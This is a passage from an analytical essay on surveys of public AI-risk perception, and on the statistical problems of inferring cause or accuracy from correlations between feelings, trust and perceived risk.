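The results on familiarity are the most surprising. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. This is the opposite of what Prediction 5 implies. It also contrasts with the 2026 Annenberg survey, in which heavy users were much less pessimistic than non-users about AI's effect on the country.

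Age explains at most part of the 26-point gap YouGov found between frequent users and non-users. Young people use AI more, and 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, against 30% of people aged 65 and over. But even if every frequent user were under 30 and every non-user were 65 or older, age alone would produce a gap of only 30 points. The two groups overlapped in age far more than that, so something else must have contributed.

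The timing may matter, because ChatGPT was less than five months old in April 2023 and frequent AI users had probably already read a good deal about AI, including the warnings. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents, according to MarketingProfs. Similarly, in Field's survey of AI experts, those more familiar with instrumental convergence were less inclined to call the risks overstated. By contrast, Travis M. found no relation between self-rated knowledge and average concern across the 16 topics (a rank correlation of -0.06), although only ten participants called themselves experts.

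Someone who uses a chatbot every day learns that it writes decent emails. This is evidence about whether AI is useful, but only weak evidence about whether a far more capable system would stay under control. A user who sees each new version do more than the last may even take warnings of catastrophe more seriously.

#### Severe but unlikely

In Hoes and Gilardi's baseline ratings, people considered existential risks less likely than AI's immediate harms but about as severe. If feelings followed severity, as in prediction 6, extinction should worry people at least as much as those harms. But people found messages about extinction the least compelling of those Trippenbach and colleagues tested.

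YouGov's April 2023 poll allows a better test because every danger on its list ends in extinction, so all are equally severe. If likelihood had little effect on feelings, roughly the same number of people should have been worried about each danger.

| Cause of extinction | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
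| Act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| Inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

Concern followed likelihood closely, with a correlation of 0.90 across these six causes. The exception is an act of God, which many people thought likely but were not concerned about. Some of them may have been religious believers who expect the end to be good, a possibility that Billet and colleagues' measure of emotional valence allows for. These figures compare causes, not people, and respondents may have adjusted one answer to match the other. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that likelihood matters little.

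People who think extinction likely also seem oddly calm. Of the voters Jain describes, 27% called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% of voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% did both, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. The other 4% who put AI in their top two were about 5% of the voters who did not call extinction likely. People who expected extinction were therefore barely more likely than others to consider AI a leading issue, though rounding could hide a modest difference.

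Some of these voters may think that extinction is a long way off or that politicians can do nothing about it. They may also have agreed with a pollster's statement that they had never thought about before. Another explanation follows from the "risk as feelings" hypothesis, which depends on people being able to picture an outcome. A lost job or a cloned voice on the phone is easy to picture, but the end of humanity may be too hard to imagine for its severity to affect people's feelings much.

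The hypothesis could still hold for very small probabilities, which these polls didn't cover. Researchers could test this by telling one group that experts put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred and another group that it is one in ten thousand, then asking both how afraid they are. Similar answers would support the hypothesis.

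## What these correlations can and cannot establish

One-time surveys can show that feelings, trust and perceived AI risk are correlated, but they rarely show why. They also don't show whether anyone's view of AI is correct.

### Four explanations for the same correlation

Suppose researchers find a correlation of -0.36 between liking AI and seeing it as risky. The table gives four explanations, with the strength of each causal link expressed as a standardized coefficient.

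| Explanation | Example | Causal links | Would perceived risk change if only the feeling changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling first | Ben finds chatbots creepy, so he judges AI to be dangerous | Liking affects risk: -0.36 | Yes |
| Judgment first | Carla concludes from reports of cyberattacks that AI is dangerous, so she comes to dislike it | Risk affects liking: -0.36 | No |
| Shared evidence | An AI system wrongly rejects Dev's insurance claim, which makes him angry and also teaches him that such systems fail | Experience affects liking (-0.6) and risk (0.6) | No |
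| Wider outlook | Elsa expects most new technology to turn out badly, so she both dislikes AI and thinks it risky | Outlook affects liking (-0.6) and risk (0.6) | No |

In the last two rows, the correlation is the product of the two links (-0.6 × 0.6 = -0.36), so all four explanations produce the same correlation. Several explanations can also be true of the same person. For example, once Carla dislikes AI, she may be more willing to believe the next alarming report.

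The four explanations have different practical consequences. If feelings shape perceived risk, a company could lower it by giving its robots friendlier faces, without making them safer. If shared evidence explains the correlation, worry should fall only when people see AI systems fail less often. The same explanations apply to trust, which is one reason researchers struggled to establish whether trust in regulators was a cause or a consequence of accepting gene technology.

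### Three causal orders for nuclear power

Researchers sometimes try to choose between explanations by fitting several causal models to the same survey. Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Searching for New Directions for Energy Policy*, did this with answers that 700 South Koreans aged 19 to 59 gave in June 2017. They measured perceived risk of nuclear energy, satisfaction with nuclear policy and support for nuclear energy, and tested three orders:

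- perceived risk affects satisfaction, which affects support
- satisfaction affects support, which affects perceived risk
- support affects perceived risk, which affects satisfaction

Kim and colleagues concluded that the data fully supported the first order and only partly supported the other two. But their regressions can't show which order is right. The table gives the t-values, which measure how clearly a coefficient differs from zero. Values above about 2 or below about -2 count as significant. All the regressions control for gender, age, education and income.

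| Two measures | t-value | t-value with the third measure held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk and satisfaction | -9.5 | 1.8 |
| Perceived risk and support | -17.2 | -13.6 |
| Satisfaction and support | 25.6 | 22.4 |

Each t-value is the same whichever of the two measures is the outcome. For example, it is -9.527 both when predicting satisfaction from perceived risk and when predicting perceived risk from satisfaction. This is because, with the same other variables held fixed, the t-value depends only on the partial correlation between the two measures, which is the same in both directions.

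The first order did best because its regressions never test the only weak link in the table, which is between perceived risk and satisfaction when support is held fixed. The other two orders do test it. The regressions skip that link whenever support is the final outcome, so an order in which satisfaction affected perceived risk, which then affected support, would have passed just as easily as the first.

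The weak link means that, among people who support nuclear energy equally, those who see more risk are about as satisfied with policy as those who see less. This would happen if support, which is close to a general liking for nuclear energy, shaped both perceived risk and satisfaction. It would also happen if perceived risk affected support, which then affected satisfaction, or if satisfaction affected support, which then affected perceived risk. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that causality may run in the reverse direction.

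### Using a third variable to find the direction

A survey can say more about direction if it includes something that affects people's feelings but not their judgments of risk, or the reverse. van der Linden (2014), in *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception*, used this approach with 808 UK adults surveyed about climate change in October 2012. Negative feelings about climate change and perceived risk had a correlation of 0.54. Two other measures were each related mainly to one of them:

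| | Negative feelings | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the causes of climate change | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Experience of floods or other extreme weather | 0.08 | 0.22 |

If knowing the causes affects perceived risk only by making people feel worse about climate change, then its effect on perceived risk (0.09) equals its effect on feelings (0.22) multiplied by the effect of feelings on perceived risk. That last effect is therefore 0.09 / 0.22, or about 0.41. The same reasoning with extreme weather gives 0.08 / 0.22, or about 0.36, for the effect of perceived risk on feelings. Van der Linden's full model, which also allows for measurement error, gives similar estimates of 0.45 and 0.40. A model with effects in both directions fitted the data better than one in which perceived risk affected feelings but not the reverse.

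The result depends on the assumption that knowledge affects perceived risk only through feelings. This is doubtful, because someone who knows that burning coal warms the planet has a reason to expect more warming regardless of how they feel about it. If 0.05 of the 0.09 came from that reasoning, the estimated effect of feelings would fall from 0.41 to 0.18. Van der Linden accordingly treats such models as a way to assess how plausible a causal order is, not as proof of it.

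To apply this method to AI, researchers would need something that changes how people feel about AI without giving them information about its dangers. Few things in ordinary life do this. Films and news stories about AI usually contain claims about what it can do, and an anxious personality may affect judgments of risk directly.

### Questions that partly ask the same thing

Researchers need to know whether they have measured two different things before they ask what caused a correlation between them. In the AIMS survey, for example, the measures of trust and risk may overlap, because Bullock and colleagues' scale for trust in industry includes a question about whether developers "can control all current and future versions" of an AI, while the risk scale includes the statement about extinction.

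A person who answers "yes" to the question about control has already rejected one of the main ways AI might cause extinction. They could still fear that someone will misuse AI, but not that its makers will lose control of it. A question about whether the heads of AI companies are honest would overlap much less with the risk scale, because an honest person can still lose control of an AI system.

The question about control also has a large effect on the trust score. Bullock and colleagues scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, then averaged this with two other answers. Changing the answer from "no" to "yes" therefore raises a person's score for trust in industry by two points, more than one standard deviation (1.83).

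The correlation is real even though the measures overlap. People who think developers can control AI do worry less, and with good reason if they are right about control. But because of the overlap, the correlation partly shows that one belief about safety goes with another, which is less interesting than a link between trusting a company and judging its product safe. The AIMS data are public, so anyone could remove the question about control and see how much the correlation of -0.39 weakens.

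### Answering habits and the one-factor check

Answers to two unrelated questions can correlate because the same people answered both. Some people agree with almost any statement, some avoid the ends of a scale, and some try to keep their answers consistent. Researchers call the resulting correlation common-method variance. In *Common Method Bias*, Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024) averaged the results of seven reviews of studies that measured the same things with several methods, and found that the method accounted for about 24% of the variation in answers.

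Many researchers use Harman's one-factor test to check for the problem. They run a factor analysis on all their questions and see how much of the variation the first factor explains. If it explains less than half, they conclude that answering habits are not a serious concern. In the AIMS data the first factor explained 37%, which Bullock and colleagues call suggestive but not definitive.

Passing the test means little. Suppose a questionnaire has 20 questions about unrelated subjects, and a habit of choosing high or low numbers accounts for 20% of the variation in every answer. Every pair of questions will then correlate at 0.20 because of this habit. The first factor will explain only about a quarter of the variation, so the questionnaire will pass. It would fail only if the habit produced correlations of nearly 0.5, which is stronger than the correlation between trust in industry and perceived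 risk. Podsakoff and colleagues advise against using the test at all, and point out that a first factor can also explain more than half the variation because the subjects of the questions really are closely related.

Answering habits can weaken a correlation as well as strengthen it. In the AIMS survey, respondents rated "I trust chatbots" and the statements about risk on the same scale of agreement. Respondents who agree with everything appear both trusting and worried, which hides part of a negative relation between trust and perceived risk. Respondents who want to seem consistent might exaggerate that relation.

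One remedy is to ask the two sets of questions some weeks apart. Podsakoff and colleagues compared correlations from one occasion with correlations from two, mostly in workplace research. When both measures were negative, like fear and perceived risk, the correlation was on average 1.44 times as large on one occasion as on two. When the predictor was positive and the outcome negative, like trust and perceived risk, it was slightly smaller on one occasion (0.94 times). If the same held for AI, a correlation of 0.50 between fear and perceived risk would fall to about 0.35 if the questions were asked separately, while the correlation for trust would hardly change. Part of any fall could come from people changing their minds in between.

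In *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, however, Bozionelos and Simmering review the evidence from human resources research and argue that people exaggerate the problem's effects.

### Imprecise scales

Random error in people's answers, such as when respondents misread questions or click carelessly, makes the measured correlation between two scales weaker than the true one.

Researchers can estimate how much this matters from each scale's reliability, usually measured with Cronbach's alpha. Alpha normally lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the answers to a scale's questions agree more closely. In the AIMS survey it was 0.88 for perceived risk and 0.76 for trust in industry. The correction takes two steps:

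1. Multiply the two reliabilities and take the square root: √(0.88 × 0.76) = 0.82.
2. Divide the observed correlation by the result: -0.39 / 0.82 = -0.48.

With perfectly reliable scales, trust in industry and perceived risk would therefore share about 23% of their variation instead of 15%.

Before the correction, trust in AI systems correlates slightly more strongly with perceived risk (-0.43) than trust in industry does (-0.39). After it, both correlations are -0.48, because the scale for trust in AI systems is more reliable (alpha = 0.90) and its correlation strengthens less. When all three correlations among these measures are corrected, the partial correlation with perceived risk, with the other kind of trust held fixed, is -0.19 for trust in AI systems and -0.17 for trust in industry. The uncorrected figures were -0.25 and -0.15. Most of the difference between the two kinds of trust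 may therefore come from the better measurement of trust in AI systems.

The corrected figures may be no closer to the truth, because the correction enlarges the whole correlation, including the part that comes from overlapping questions. The correction is also too small when answering habits make a scale look more reliable than it is. For example, someone who always chooses high numbers gives answers that agree with one another.

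### Groups that an average can hide

A single correlation can describe a population badly when groups within it differ. Suppose that trust and perceived risk correlate at -0.78 in one half of the population and not at all in the other, and that the two halves have the same average and spread on both measures. The correlation for the whole population would be -0.39.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* looks for such groups among 5,255 US adults whom Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024. The researchers grouped people by their answers to nine questions about AI, including six about specific concerns such as privacy and job loss, and compared the groups' views on driving. In the table, the rating of phone use while driving runs from 1 (a major problem) to 3 (not a problem), and the rating of AI against human drivers runs from 1 (AI drives much better) to 4 (humans drive much better).

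| Group | Share | Usual answer on the six concerns | Phone use at the wheel | AI or human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | No usual answer | 1.45 | 2.32 |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned | 1.39 | 2.64 |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned | 1.20 | 2.47 |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned | 1.19 | 2.42 |

The Moderate Skeptics had a lower opinion of AI drivers than the people most alarmed about AI did. A correlation between concern about AI and opinion of AI drivers would miss this, because it measures only how steadily opinion moves in one direction as concern rises.

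The results also offer some support for the wider outlook explanation. The Extreme Alarm group gave the most serious ratings to all six driving hazards in the survey, including speeding and drunk driving, which have nothing to do with AI. But the differences were small, and the Concerned Pragmatists rated phone use as almost equally serious. A habit of choosing the strongest answer on any scale would produce a similar pattern.

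The division of Americans into exactly these four groups is also doubtful. The statistical fit kept improving as the researchers added groups, up to seven, the most they tried. They rejected a five-group version because one group would have contained only 1.5% of the sample. Their method also assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated within a group, which was wrong for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. Three of the groups differ mainly in whether their members chose "somewhat", "very" or "extremely", so the researchers may have divided a single scale of concern into parts.

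### Explaining a judgment and showing that it is wrong

Even if better surveys removed all these problems and showed that dislike makes people see more risk in AI, those people could still be right about the risk. A buyer who distrusts a used-car dealer because of his smile has a poor reason for her suspicion, but the car may still have a faulty gearbox. Rejecting a belief only because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy.

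The correlation might still be some evidence that people are mistaken, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose a correlation as strong as the observed one has a probability of 0.9 if people's feelings about AI mislead them about its risks, and 0.8 if their feelings track the evidence. The probability is high even if feelings track the evidence, because people who have seen more signs of danger would also like AI less.

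1. Start with even odds, so each hypothesis has a probability of 0.5.
2. Multiply each by the probability of the correlation: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.
3. Divide the first result by the sum of both: 0.45 / 0.85 = 0.53.

The correlation raises the probability that feelings mislead people only from 50% to about 53%. That probability would rise to 75% if the correlation had a probability of just 0.3 when feelings track evidence. Repeating the survey would not help much, since we would expect a correlation found once to appear again under either hypothesis.

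People who dismiss public alarm about AI have a point, because if millions of people judge AI by a shared feeling, their agreement is weak evidence of danger. Suppose 1,000 people estimate a risk and their errors correlate at 0.2, perhaps because they all saw the same films. Their average is about as reliable as the average of five people whose errors are independent. A poll in which most Americans call AI dangerous is therefore much weaker evidence than the same verdict from 1,000 inspectors who each examined the technology separately.

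But the same argument applies to people who are calm about AI. Because trust and perceived risk are negatively correlated, a person's level of trust predicts low estimates of risk just as well as high ones. If an executive says that worried people are only reacting to a feeling, his own confidence may likewise come from liking the product. The correlation can't show which group is mistaken, or whether the truth lies between them. If feelings drive opinion on both sides, neither public alarm nor public calm is a good reason to change an estimate of the danger.

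### Why accuracy is hard to test

To find out who is mistaken, researchers have to compare judgments with outcomes, which they can do for many older hazards because governments record deaths. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, Americans estimated how many people died each year from 41 causes. They overestimated deaths from rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes and underestimated deaths from common ones such as diabetes and strokes. Researchers can also use death records to check whether people overestimate dreaded causes more than equally common causes that they don't dread.

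In an invented example, people estimate the probability that each of 20 harmful events involving AI will happen within a year. Those who dislike AI give an average of 45%, and those who like it give 15%.

| Events that happen | People who dislike AI | People who like AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 (15%) | 30 points too high | Correct on average |
| 6 of 20 (30%) | 15 points too high | 15 points too low |
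| 9 of 20 (45%) | Correct on average | 30 points too low |

The correlation between liking AI and expecting harm is the same in all three rows. Only the outcomes show who was wrong.

Researchers can't yet make this comparison for AI catastrophe, because it has never happened and the systems that most worry people are more capable than existing ones. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to make the comparison. A single outcome would also be weak evidence of who had judged the probability well. If no catastrophe has occurred by 2050, a person who gave it a 5% chance and one who gave it 30% will both have said that it probably wouldn't happen.

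### Studies that would separate the explanations

Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show whether feelings or perceived risk changes first. Researchers could measure both in January and again in June. The results would favor the explanation that feelings come first if, among people who saw equal risk in January, those who disliked AI more then saw more risk in June, but among people who liked AI equally in January, those who saw more risk then did not like it less in June. Van der Linden cites a 2005 study of this kind on other risks, by Kobbeltved and colleagues, which found that judgments of risk led to negative emotions over time but not the reverse.

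Comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones also removes the influence of a stable outlook like Elsa's. It doesn't remove the influence of news that changes feelings and judgments together. Interviews months apart could also miss effects that take only minutes.

Researchers already use repeated interviews to study other attitudes to AI. *How trust prospectively predicts perceived fairness and learning motivation* describes a study in which students at three universities in eastern China answered questions about AI teaching assistants three times. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports on 114 people over more than a year. On a five-point scale, their average positive attitude to AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and their average negative attitude from 3.45 to 3.17. A single scale from negative to positive would have hidden most of both declines, because the gap between the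 two averages hardly changed. Surveys that follow people over time should therefore measure good and bad feelings about AI separately.

Researchers could test the feeling-first explanation more directly by frightening people with a film unrelated to AI, then asking how likely AI is to cause a particular harm. They would need about 400 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. To test the judgment-first explanation, researchers could present evidence that AI is dangerous in a flat, factual tone and see whether people come to like AI less.

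Scored forecasts would test whether feelings about AI make people less accurate. Researchers would measure those feelings, then ask for probabilities of good and bad events that will be settled within a year or two, such as the approval of an AI-designed drug or a cyberattack of a stated size. If people who dislike AI overestimate the harms and underestimate the benefits, their dislike is probably misleading them. If they overestimate both, they may just tend to give high numbers. Accuracy about next year's cyberattacks may not carry over to forecasts of human extinction, but it would be better evidence of whether feelings distort judgment than any correlation between feelings and perceived risk.

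Surveys of experts should measure feelings too. If people rely on feelings mainly when they lack knowledge, experts' feelings should predict little of the risk they perceive. Brauner and colleagues found a weaker link between valence and perceived risk among experts than among the public, but they did not ask how experts felt about AI as a whole.

A better survey would ask AI researchers how they feel about AI, which arguments about catastrophe they know, who employs them and how likely they think a catastrophe is. If researchers who know the same arguments still give higher estimates when they like AI less, differences in knowledge can't fully explain the correlation. Their estimates might still have shaped their feelings, so it would be better to interview people before and after they study the arguments.
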